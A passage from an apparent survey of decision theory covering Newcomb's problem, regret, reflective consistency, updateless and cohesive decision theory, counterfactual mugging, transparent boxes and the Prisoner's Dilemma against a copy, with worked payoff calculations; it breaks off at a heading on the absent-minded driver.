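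Plommer tentatively accepts this defence, but without the mixed decision. Still, it is hard to see how Johnny could carry out either act. If his hand moves towards the button and his credence that he will push rises to 15%, pushing is worth −4.85 and he will want to stop. If he draws back and the credence falls to 5%, pushing is worth 5.05 and he will want to go on. He must either keep his equilibrium credences until it is too late to turn back or go through with an act he now thinks is worse, and Plommer is not comfortable with either option.

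Anyone who shares Egan's intuition will also find Joyce's verdict too lenient. It permits Johnny to push when he thinks there is a one in eleven chance that he is a psychopath, even though he also thinks that nine in ten people who push are psychopaths. Joyce can consistently reply that Johnny doesn't yet know that he will push, but Johnny is about to decide whether he does.

### Scoring options against a benchmark

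Wedgwood wants a theory on which Johnny doesn't press the button and the agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes. He starts from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf replies that people can decide only what to do with the time they are given. The agent can't affect which state she is in, so Wedgwood thinks her decision shouldn't depend on whether one state is better than another. She should consider only how her options compare within each state.

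When there are two options, he uses their average payoff in each state as a benchmark and scores each option by how far its payoff is above or below that benchmark. He then weights the scores by the probabilities of the states conditional on choosing that option, as EDT would. The benchmark is −50 if Johnny is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't.

- pushing: 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5
- not pushing: 0 × 50 + 1 × (−5) = −5

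Johnny therefore shouldn't push. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +$500 in both states and one-boxing scores −$500, so the agent takes both boxes no matter how accurate the predictor is.

Minimizing expected regret is a version of this theory with a different benchmark, the best payoff available in each state. An option's shortfall from that benchmark is its fixed-state regret. Johnny's expected regret is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if he pushes and 10 if he doesn't, so on this version too he shouldn't push. Wedgwood thinks the benchmark is too extreme, because an option is penalized for falling short of the best but gets no credit for beating the rest by a wide margin.

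When there are more than two options, Wedgwood's own benchmark has a problem, because adding terrible options can change which option his theory recommends. Suppose a reliable predictor fills two boxes, Left and Right, and the agent may take one. If it expected her to take Left, it put $100 in Left and $120 in Right. If it expected her to take Right, it put $1,000 in Left and $500 in Right. When the prediction is correct, taking Left gets her $20 less than the other box would have, and taking Right gets her $500 less, so the theory recommends Left. But she could also do many terrible things, such as giving all her money to the politician she most despises. Including these in the average lowers the benchmark by about the same large amount in both states. The scores then depend almost entirely on the $100 she expects from Left and the $500 she expects from Right, so the theory recommends Right.

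As a repair, Wedgwood suggests leaving out any option that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose or that another option dominates. Adding a third serious option can still reverse the ranking of the first two. He gives an example with three boxes in which, when the agent has only two to choose from, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He accepts this because a choice among three boxes is a different situation from a choice between two.

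That reply is reasonable, but the repair makes the agent's ranking depend on what she expects herself to do, and that dependence caused the instability in the first place. Johnny starts out almost 99% sure that he won't push, so if that counts as virtual certainty, he never had to consider pushing.

### Choices that look better once made

Learning one's choice can also be reassuring. In one of Fusco's examples, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left either $10 in Hoboken, after predicting that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus, after predicting that she would go. Whichever she chooses, she will then be sure that the other choice would have earned her nothing, so both choices are ratifiable.

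If she is 75% confident that she will stay, perhaps because she always has, the causal expected value of staying is 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and that of going is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. Under Skyrms's rules, she therefore becomes steadily more confident in staying, until she is sure that she will stay and get $10. To reach the $15, she would have to become more confident of going while going still looked worse. The value of her indecision would fall from about $6.56 to $6 before rising to $15. Fusco sees no reason to forbid this, and would require only that the agent end with a ratifiable choice, which permits the trip to Secaucus but doesn't require it.

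This example shows that having no regret after choosing can be too easy a standard to meet. The woman who stays is certain that she did the right thing, and her expected fixed-state regret is zero. Yet if the forecast follows her policy, staying has a policy regret of $5. Wedgwood's benchmark favours Secaucus by 7.5 to 5, and Arntzenius would also choose Secaucus, because he requires the best equilibrium.

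Fusco mainly aims to answer Adam Elga's argument against CDT. Suppose an agent is very confident that certain deterministic laws are true. It seems that she should accept a bet on them. CDT also tells her to take both boxes in a Newcomb problem where the opaque box contains the million if the distant past was such that, under those laws, she would take only one box. Elga proved, on plausible assumptions, that no single set of credences supports both choices. Fusco replies that the agent can begin both problems with the same credences and still act on different ones, because the prizes change what she expects herself to do. In each problem she ends up believing that she did better than she would have by choosing otherwise.

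### A friend's guess and two boxes

The psychopath button may be too strange a case to count against a general rule. *An immediate regret principle* (Pruss, 2025) starts from a rule that sounds like common sense: a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it is enough to make regretting it rational. The rule supports two-boxing, since a one-boxer regrets leaving the $1,000 as soon as she has decided.

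Pruss then describes a game that anyone could play. A player takes one of two opaque boxes, after somebody has put $1,000 in the box he expected her not to take. He only has to guess right more often than not, which a friend might well do. Suppose he is right 60% of the time. Once the player settles on box A, she should expect $400 from A and $600 from B, so she regrets not choosing B. If she settles on B, she regrets not choosing A.

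Either both choices are irrational, or the rule is false. Pruss leans towards rejecting the rule, and that seems the better answer. The boxes are alike, the player has to take one, and nobody could tell her what she did wrong. Policy regret doesn't count against her choice of box either, because always taking A and always taking B both earn $400 on average.

She may be able to avoid regret by tossing a coin. If her friend can't foresee the toss, each box is worth $500 to her even after she knows which one she is taking. But suppose he always recognises people who are going to toss a coin and, like Nozick's predictor, leaves both boxes empty for them. Tossing is still ratifiable, because someone sure of tossing expects nothing from either box. The weak "no regrets" rule therefore requires her worst option, which is to toss the coin and get nothing, when she could have picked a box and averaged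 $400. The strong rule has a different problem, which is that it can forbid every option an agent has.

Pruss suggests a more modest principle: learning that one has *rationally* made a decision never makes regret rationally required. To reconcile this with the example of boxes A and B, he says that taking A is neither rational nor irrational. The principle's strength depends on what "rationally" means. If it means "permissibly", the principle implies that the player may not permissibly take either box, which is hard to believe. If it means "as reason requires", the example doesn't refute the principle, since reason doesn't require her to take A or B. But in Newcomb's problem the principle then implies only that reason doesn't require one-boxing, which a one-boxer could accept.

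Recent work adds a safe option to such cases, and Jack Spencer and Wells argue that CDT then recommends a gamble when it is rational to play safe. Pruss's game illustrates their complaint if the guesser never errs and the player may take a sure $400 instead of a box. While she is evenly divided between the boxes, she values each at $500 and prefers either to the $400, although anyone who takes a box leaves with nothing. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT gives this advice only to agents who are indifferent to risk. A causal agent who prefers a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000 takes the money. Causal theorists can therefore either allow for risk aversion or hold that it is irrational and reject the intuition that one should play safe. However, allowing for it helps only when the sure payment is fairly large. Hardly anyone would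 prefer a sure $1 to an even chance of $1,000, and those who took a box would still leave with nothing.

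## Choosing a policy in advance, and the standpoint from which it is judged

An agent can judge a choice after it has seen the boxes, or after it knows what it chose. It can also ask, before it has learned anything, which rule it would like to follow when the time comes. If it would bind itself to another rule, or rebuild itself as a different kind of agent, then its present rule isn't the best one to have by its own standards. Many defenders of one-boxing think a good decision theory should never leave its followers wanting to make such a change.

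### Reflective consistency

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent that uses it wishes she had a different one. He applies the term both to a program that can act on the wish because it has access to its own code and to a person who may only be able to feel wistful.

Economists had already studied a narrower problem, dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent predictably changes her mind about the same options as time passes. Suppose she prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, as many people do. A die roll at noon gives her a 34% chance of staying in a game, and a switch determines whether she then gets the sure $2,400 or the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, setting the switch to the gamble gives her a 33% chance of $2,500 overall, which she prefers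 to a 34% chance of $2,400, so she pays a penny to set it that way. If she is still in the game after noon, she prefers the sure $2,400 and pays another penny to set the switch back. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she would like her later self to decide differently.

A causal agent in Newcomb's problem never changes its mind in this way, because it always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Yudkowsky argues that it is still reflectively inconsistent. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor with 90% accuracy will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday it can leave its code alone or add the clause "in Newcomb's problem, take one box". Adding the clause would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so even by the causal formula the agent should pay up to $799,000 for the rewrite, which is the policy regret of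 two-boxing. Causal theorists accept that figure as long as the agent chooses its policy before the predictor examines it.

EDT fails the same test in a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. The organizers of a trial give each participant one of two sodas at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. At the ice cream counter, an evidential agent therefore values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. Before it drinks the soda, committing to a flavour would be no evidence about which soda it will get. Chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so it would commit to vanilla. When Yudkowsky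 put both problems to four friends, three took one box and all four chose vanilla. He admits that the sample is small, but in both problems the three one-boxers chose what it would have been best to commit to in advance, and neither CDT nor EDT does that.

Failing the test isn't always a fault. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering what is in them. It can read her thoughts, so she can't pretend. If she can edit her own code, she should make herself an alphabetizer for this choice, but this hardly shows that alphabetizing is rational. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in problems that he considers fair, and this one isn't. Passing the test doesn't always support a theory either, since an agent that valued causal reasoning for its own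 sake above any sum of money would refuse every rewrite and be perfectly consistent.

In a large class of problems, the outcome depends on the agent only through acts it has already performed. No other algorithm can do better than CDT on these problems, so a causal agent has no reason to rebuild itself. Newcomb's problem falls outside this class because the predictor responds to an act that the agent hasn't performed yet.

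### Predictions already made

The causal agent would not, however, rewrite itself to one-box in every Newcomb problem. Suppose it will face two such problems on Wednesday, one with a predictor that examined it last Sunday and one with a predictor that will examine it on Tuesday. On Monday it can still affect what Tuesday's predictor will see, so a clause telling it to one-box in that problem is worth $799,000. It can no longer affect what Sunday's predictor put in the box, so one-boxing there would only cost it $1,000. By causal reckoning, the best rewrite is "take one box if the predictor examined me after Monday, and both boxes otherwise". Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that a causal agent might prefer some third algorithm to both its present one and one with a plain one-boxing clause.

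If Sunday's predictor was good enough to foresee the rewrite, it probably left its box empty. The agent then gets $1,000 from one predictor and $1,000,000 from the other, although the two problems differ only in their dates. By the standard of policy regret, the rewritten agent still has a regret of $799,000 with Sunday's predictor. The agent itself disregards that regret because nothing it could have done on Monday would have avoided it.

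The date can also expose an agent to blackmail. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses a case from Soares and Fallenstein in which a researcher has copied an artificial agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100 to stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. After he has copied the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays.

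Let p be a causal agent's credence that the researcher will release the virus. Rewriting itself to refuse is worth −$150 × p, because as a refuser it would have to suffer the damage. Not rewriting is worth −$100 × p. The researcher is reasoning about a copy that the rewrite can't affect, so the agent holds p fixed and doesn't rewrite itself. The researcher predicts this from the copy and releases the virus. If the original code had led the agent to make itself a refuser, he would not have released it.

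Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even a causal agent that chooses whole policies would give in here, because the policy it picks now can't influence a copy made earlier. Barnett disagrees, proposing a policy-based version of CDT in which the agent intervenes on its policy instead of its act. The policy is located in the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding, which for a program is the original source code. Copying code is an ordinary causal process, so a different policy would have produced a different copy, and refusing to pay is therefore the best policy. The same reasoning leads to one-boxing.

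This gets the one-boxer's results from causal effects alone, without asking what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares could have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary supposition, true of some possible agents and false of others. But Barnett's agent has to deliberate as if it could still settle something that happened before it began deliberating, and a causal theorist will say that it can't. Barnett also extends the agent's control back only to its source code, not to the programmer who wrote it, so the agent would again be unable to influence a prediction made by studying only the programmer, before any code existed.

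### If only the agent could bind itself

A defender of standard decision theory can blame these losses on the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne gave this reply in 2004 to some cases that don't involve predictors. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

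Taking any one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She reasons like this every time, eats the whole apple and ends up at −9. If she could irrevocably bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking only the first hundred pieces, say, and would stay in Eden having eaten nearly all of the apple. The three authors conclude that her reasoning is sound and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

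Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalizes their reply into the binding principle, which holds that a decision theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He then argues that the principle is false. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, with more options. Just as nobody defends a theory by pointing out that it works well for omniscient agents, good advice for an Eve who can bind herself doesn't excuse bad advice for one who can't.

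The principle wouldn't protect CDT from Newcomb's problem anyway. Meacham considers a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. A causal agent able to bind itself at any moment of its life would still take both boxes, because binding itself could not affect the forecast. An evidential agent would bind itself whenever this helped, since doing so would be evidence about the forecast.

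Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. If no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result isn't a mark against any particular theory. But he can write down a theory that does avoid these results, by telling the agent to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. He first called it committal decision theory and later cohesive decision theory. It uses comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes the agent's beliefs at the time. The value of a strategy S is

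W(S) = Σ P₀(w : S) × u₀(w), summed over the possible worlds w

Here P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities. Reading the colon as conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and reading it as the probability that w would come about if the agent followed S gives a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that this strategy assigns to the present problem. The theory doesn't require willpower or any earlier promise. Updateless decision theory, which people on LessWrong developed separately, has much the same form.

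"Do what you would have bound yourself to do" can also be bad advice. Meacham's own example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under his theory she should go, although she will probably drink. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550, but people who preregistered last year get $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Someone who can't remember whether she preregistered, and has credence p that she did, should value joining at $100 × p − $50 and join only if p is at least one half. If she joins because that was part of the best plan, but she never preregistered, she loses $50.

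Barnett avoids this by letting the agent choose only the part of its policy that concerns the present act and treating the preregistration as a fact it is unsure about. The same restriction would keep the alcoholic at home if she treats her later drinking as something to predict, not something to choose now. So a theory of this kind needs a rule for how much of its past and future the agent may treat as under its control.

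### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an updating agent and a planning agent differ over money alone, rather than over dates and self-control as in the earlier cases. A predictor who is always honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns the rules and the result, tails, at the same time.

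| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | +$4,950 | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged before the coin toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so refusing has a regret of $4,950 and paying has none. Judged after the coin lands tails, paying has a regret of $100 and refusing has none. Either policy therefore has regret from one of the two standpoints.

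Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. The evidential agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying isn't evidence of anything good. An updateless agent pays, even if the predictor is somewhat unreliable. If he is right with probability q, then before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying is worth $5,000 × q − $50 and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 0.505. This is the Newcomb threshold, ½ × (1 + x/z), with x = $100 and z = $10,000.

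In most problems it makes no difference whether an agent plans ahead or waits and updates. If what it does after one observation has no effect on its payoff after any other, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(o) × V(π(o) | o), summed over the observations o

and the agent makes this as large as possible by choosing the best act for each observation separately. An updating agent does the same thing one observation at a time. In the mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails, so the sum no longer splits up. Given the same prior, an updating agent and an updateless one can disagree only where there is a link of this kind.

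Barnett considers a version with a $5 payment and a $1,000,000 prize, in which the policy of paying is worth $499,997.50. An agent that evaluates whole policies would still refuse to pay if it treated the result of the coin flip as settled. Barnett therefore requires the agent to disregard whatever it observed between when its policy came into being and when it acts.

One worry is that a swindler could toss a coin until it lands tails and then tell the same story. Barnett answers that this would be a different problem, in which nobody pays out after heads, so the best policy is to refuse. The objection that only the actual world matters is harder to answer. On this view, the coin landed tails, the $10,000 will never arrive, and the agent would be giving up real money for the sake of a world it knows isn't its own. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in this case, but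 accepts the result because the same disregard for observations gives better results in other cases.

The example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take him home if the traveller is going to pay a reward on arrival, and the traveller can't lie convincingly. Once home, a causal or evidential agent would notice that it is safe and keep its money. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves the agent in the desert. Barnett's agent disregards the fact that it has arrived, so it would pay, and the driver takes it home.

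This makes a good case for paying the driver, but it doesn't fully justify paying the mugger. A traveller who pays is alive in the actual world because he was going to pay, whereas an agent who pays the mugger after tails loses $100 in the actual world and gets nothing for it. Someone who thinks a policy should do well in the world where the agent ends up can pay the driver for that reason and still refuse the mugger.

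### What the predictor checks when both boxes are transparent

The traveller's problem is close to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Authors disagree about that version partly because they have different predictors in mind. Before deciding whether to fill box B, the predictor might check what the agent would do on seeing it full, on seeing it empty, or both. In Gibbard and Harper's case, as Meacham presents it, the predictor forecasts the act the agent will actually perform. This version excludes anyone whose policy would falsify every forecast. If a policy would make either forecast come true, the predictor leaves box B empty. The table gives the payoffs when the predictor never errs.

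| Agent's policy | Fills B if agent would one-box on seeing it full | Fills B if agent would one-box on seeing it empty | Fills B only if agent would one-box in both cases | Forecasts the actual act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box if B is full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if B is full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | Barred |
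| Both boxes whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

So an updateless agent does not always leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor checks only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 when box B is empty. When this predictor is right 90% of the time, taking both boxes if B is empty raises the agent's average from $900,000 to $900,100. If the predictor checks only what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is to take both boxes when B is full.

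The strangest advice comes from the version in which the agent must one-box in both cases. If the predictor never errs, a committed one-boxer never sees an empty box. At 90% accuracy, she sees one in one game out of ten, and then she leaves a visible $1,000 behind and gets nothing. If she planned to take both boxes when she saw an empty one, the predictor would usually predict this, and her average would fall from $900,000 to 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900.

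In every version, causal and evidential agents take both boxes whatever they see. The two theories agree because once an agent can see what is in box B, its choice is no evidence about the contents. Either agent would have chosen to bind itself to one-boxing if it could have done so before the predictor made the forecast.

Many philosophers think that those agents are choosing correctly and that the policy theories are wrong. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the advice to one-box here as "insane". According to *Why ain'cha rich?*, Arntzenius uses the case against the wealth argument, as an example in which agents who follow EDT predictably do worse than agents who follow some other rule. The example is a problem for an evidential theorist only if she agrees that the other rule is a bad one. A defender of updateless choice can agree that the evidential agent does worse and say that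 it also chose badly.

One-boxing can be defended on the grounds that if the agent were the sort of person to take both boxes on seeing B full, a good predictor would almost never have shown her a full box. The objection is that she is already looking at a full box, and nothing she does now will empty it. Both statements are true, but the first seems decisive if we judge her policy from before the prediction, and the second if we judge her choice after she has seen the box.

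### One question or two

Perhaps the two sides don't disagree, because they are answering different questions. The philosopher William MacAskill argues roughly this in a critique of functional decision theory, and the researcher Cole Wyeth separates action theory, which asks what to do now, from policy theory, which asks what rule to follow. On this view, "take both boxes" can be the right answer about the act while "be a one-boxer" is the right answer about the policy, and Rachel makes no mistake when she wishes she were a refuser and still takes the $1,000. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes a similar division to make updateless verdicts easier to accept. It presents them as the result of cooperating with one's past self, a consideration that lies outside decision theory proper.

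Some defenders of updateless theories reject this truce. They argue that CDT and EDT treat decision theory as a source of advice. The adviser starts with an agent's present beliefs and options and says what to do, without asking how an agent of that kind came to be there. A designer works differently. She has a decision procedure, which takes beliefs and options as its input and gives an act as its output, and she wants to know how it will perform. For her, a decision problem is a description of a world with a gap in it:

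decision procedure → (what happens, how good it is)

She puts the procedure into the gap and runs the world, which may include random events. The world can run the procedure several times with different inputs, as a predictor does when he works out what an agent would do after tails, but it cannot use information about how the procedure works inside. The better procedure is the one with the higher average payoff over a broad range of problems.

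This lets the designer notice when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. In the smoking case, for example, everybody who follows CDT smokes, so there are no abstainers among them for comparison, and smoking is no evidence about which of them has the lesion. A causal agent who is told that smoking is a sign of cancer for someone like her is therefore told something false. Defenders of the design view call a problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when the procedure runs. They think it is unfair to misinform an agent and then criticize what it does. A problem may be calibrated for one procedure but not for another, and if a procedure could never end up in a supposed counterexample, they usually count that in its favor.

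The transparent-box problem passes this check because we can run it on any procedure. We work out what the procedure would do on seeing a full box, fill the box or leave it empty accordingly, and then let the procedure choose. However, the prediction is about what the procedure would do on seeing a full box, and the actual box may be empty. There are two ways to treat such imagined observations.

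On the more permissive standard, the agent's beliefs need to be right only when it actually makes the observation. Updateless agents then get the best average in transparent Newcomb and in the mugging. On the stricter standard, the beliefs must be right whenever the agent's decision procedure is used, including when the predictor uses it to work out what the agent would do. An agent that seems to see tails then can't be sure that the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, the predictor uses the procedure once to work out what the agent would do after tails, and if it landed tails, the agent uses it once for real. The agent should therefore assign each possibility a probability of one half, and paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even if the agent updates on everything it knows. A causal agent that cares about the money its real counterpart would receive also pays, for much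 the same reason that Neal gives for one-boxing when the predictor uses simulations.

The stricter standard removes the disagreement over the mugging, but it has odd consequences. It requires a view about how to count real and imagined agents, which is also disputed. It also implies that if a predictor idly imagined the agent in some situation and did nothing with the result, that would change what the agent ought to believe. Defenders of updateless choice tend to favour the permissive standard because it allows more problems, especially those with powerful predictors.

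A causal theorist can accept all of this as an account of design. She never denied that one-boxers have the higher average payoff, and a contest that ranks procedures by average payoff already measures policy regret. The design view adds a reason to distrust some counterexamples, and it raises the question of what good the advice is if nobody would build an agent to follow it. She might answer with Lewis, who in 1981 wanted decision theory to advise even agents who are somewhat irrational and don't know themselves well. Such people exist, and their beliefs about their own choices aren't calibrated. An adviser has to help them as they are, even though a designer wouldn't introduce those flaws on purpose.

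### The choice of prior

Defenders of the design view concede that although each calibrated problem has an updateless policy that does best in it, no single updateless procedure does best in all of them. To calculate the policy, the agent needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. An agent using CDT or EDT needs only its present beliefs, including its causal beliefs in the case of CDT.

The difficulty is plainest when the predictor uses a fact of mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose he asks for $100 if the thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd. If it is even, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. The agent works out the digit and finds that it is odd. If r is the probability that its prior gives to an even digit, the policy of paying is worth

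$10,000 × r − $100 × (1 − r)

which is positive when r is above about 1%. An agent whose prior was ignorant of the digit sets r at one half and pays. An agent whose prior already included the arithmetic sets r at zero and refuses. The two now have exactly the same beliefs about pi, and nothing in those beliefs determines which of them has the right prior.

The prior also has to cover other predictors the agent might have met. For example, a second predictor might give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the mugger and nothing to anyone who would pay. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 per mugging, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 per meeting with the second predictor, so paying is better only if muggings are at least about twice as likely as those meetings. An agent asked for $100 knows it has met the mugger, but if it is updateless, it must still use the odds from before it knew.

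Meacham mentions several possible sources for the prior. It might be the agent's actual first credences, but a newborn may have no opinions about predictors, and any it has deserve no special authority. It might instead be the credences that the agent ought to have without any evidence. Objective Bayesians think that everyone should share these, while subjective Bayesians think that they can differ from person to person, so that two people who now agree about everything could be right to treat the mugger differently. Or it might be the initial credences of some ideal subject in the agent's position. Meacham also constructs a version of his theory that uses the agent's present estimate of what its initial credences were. Barnett thinks that going back to initial credences is a mistake. On this view, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should reason from a time before the forecast, but it doesn't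 need to throw away evidence to do so. Barnett's agent therefore keeps its present credences, except that it sets aside what it observed after its policy came into being. This leaves fewer choices to make about the prior, though the agent still needs to know when its policy began.

One objection is that if no prior is privileged, it is reasonable for the agent to use its current beliefs, which at least take account of everything it has learned. Meacham replies that this objection is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means what the standard theories recommend, the objector is assuming that those theories are correct. If it means what cohesive theory recommends, an agent that follows cohesive theory is already acting reasonably, and its strategy does respond to what it learns.

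The design view's defenders reply more directly that the ex ante standpoint gives all of an agent's decisions a common purpose, even if it is no truer than any other standpoint. Without a common purpose, the decisions can work against each other. Before the toss, an agent that has heard about the mugging would pay up to $4,950 for a lock that forces it to hand over the $100. After the coin lands tails, the same agent would pay someone up to $100 to break the lock. The defenders compare an agent with an animal, whose heart, teeth and skin all serve the same life, and say that good advice shouldn't set an agent's parts against each other.

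But people also lose money by disagreeing, and nobody concludes that they must share their opinions. If Ann is 60% confident that it will rain and Bob is 60% confident that it won't, a bookmaker can sell each of them, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if they are right. He collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar whatever the weather, so Ann and Bob lose 20 cents between them, yet neither has to be irrational. The philosopher David Christensen used this comparison to question whether a person's beliefs have to cohere over time. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree that they don't in general have to, but argue that there is rational pressure towards coherence in particular cases. The lock and the lock-breaker therefore don't show by themselves that the agent is irrational. The defender of updateless choice has to show that the agent's earlier and later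 selves are more like two parts of one body than like Ann and Bob.

One way to make the reply precise is to say that an agent's decisions conflict when some other policy would be better from every standpoint at which its policy is consulted. In a symmetrical mugging, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 after either result, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. The agent would prefer the policy of paying whether it sees heads or tails, so refusing counts as a conflict.

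In the original mugging, the outcome depends only on what the agent would do after tails, and from the standpoint of an agent that has seen tails, refusing is $100 better. The principle condemns refusal only if that agent also cares about the money it would have received after heads. Defenders of the design view accept that it may not. An agent might care only about money in the real world, so it would learn which world's money it cares about by learning how the coin landed. They admit that they haven't fully worked out this idea, but it would allow an agent to refuse the mugger without working against itself.

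## Regret when the other party is a copy of oneself

An agent that refuses to pay the mugger loses nothing in the actual world. An agent facing a copy of itself is in a different position because the copy is as real as the agent, and the copy's choice affects the agent's payoff.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in numbers

Suppose an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself in another room, and each player wants only its own payoff. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They play once, so they can't learn to cooperate over many rounds, as some programs do.

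| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects | Fixed-state regret with an exact copy | Policy regret with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that cooperates gets 3, because its copy cooperates too. If we hold the copy's choice fixed, the agent would have gotten 5 by defecting, so it has a fixed-state regret of 2. An agent that defects gets 1 and has no fixed-state regret, since it would get 0 by cooperating with a defector. But if its policy had been to cooperate, its copy would have cooperated too and it would have gotten 3, so defecting has a policy regret of 2. In Newcomb's problem, the policy regret of two-boxing was far larger than the $1,000 fixed-state regret of one-boxing. Here the two regrets are equal, so we can't choose between them by comparing their sizes.

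Now suppose the copy is imperfect and matches the agent's choice with probability q, whatever the agent does.

- cooperating: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q
- defecting: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperating does better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so defecting has a policy regret of 1.3. At 60%, cooperating has a policy regret of 0.8. The threshold is well above the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because a mismatch matters more here. A lone defector gets 5 more than a lone cooperator, while mutual cooperation gives each player only 2 more than mutual defection, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 2).

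### Superrationality

The best-known argument for cooperating comes from a 1983 *Scientific American* column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It applies to any players who reason equally well, not just copies. Both players face the same problem, so if it has a right answer, both will find it and make the same choice. They will then get either 3 each or 1 each, and a player who sees this will cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do so too.

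A causal theorist can agree that both players will make the same choice, but it follows only that if defecting is rational, both will defect. To argue for cooperation, Hofstadter has to judge each choice by what would happen if both players made it. But each player controls only one choice, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. The causal theorist also denies that the payoffs of 5 and 0 are irrelevant just because they won't occur. It may be certain that someone won't jump out of a window, but she still could, and she is right to consider what would happen if she did.

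Defenders of cooperation reply that the causal agent is using the wrong numbers. If it is 90% confident that its copy will defect, it values cooperating at 0.3, yet everyone who cooperates with an exact copy gets 3. The same dispute about acts not performed came up in Newcomb's problem. The case of exact copies makes 0.3 look like a strange figure to act on, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

Hofstadter's argument is weaker for ordinary people. He offered this game, with the same payoffs in dollars, to twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all nineteen others. Six cooperated and fourteen defected. The cooperators earned $15 each and the defectors $43, while universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57. Each cooperator's choice matched those of only five of the other nineteen players, or 26%, far below the required 71%. So even someone who judges by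 policy regret needs evidence that the other player will make the same choice, and knowing that the other player is intelligent isn't enough.

### The absent-minded driver

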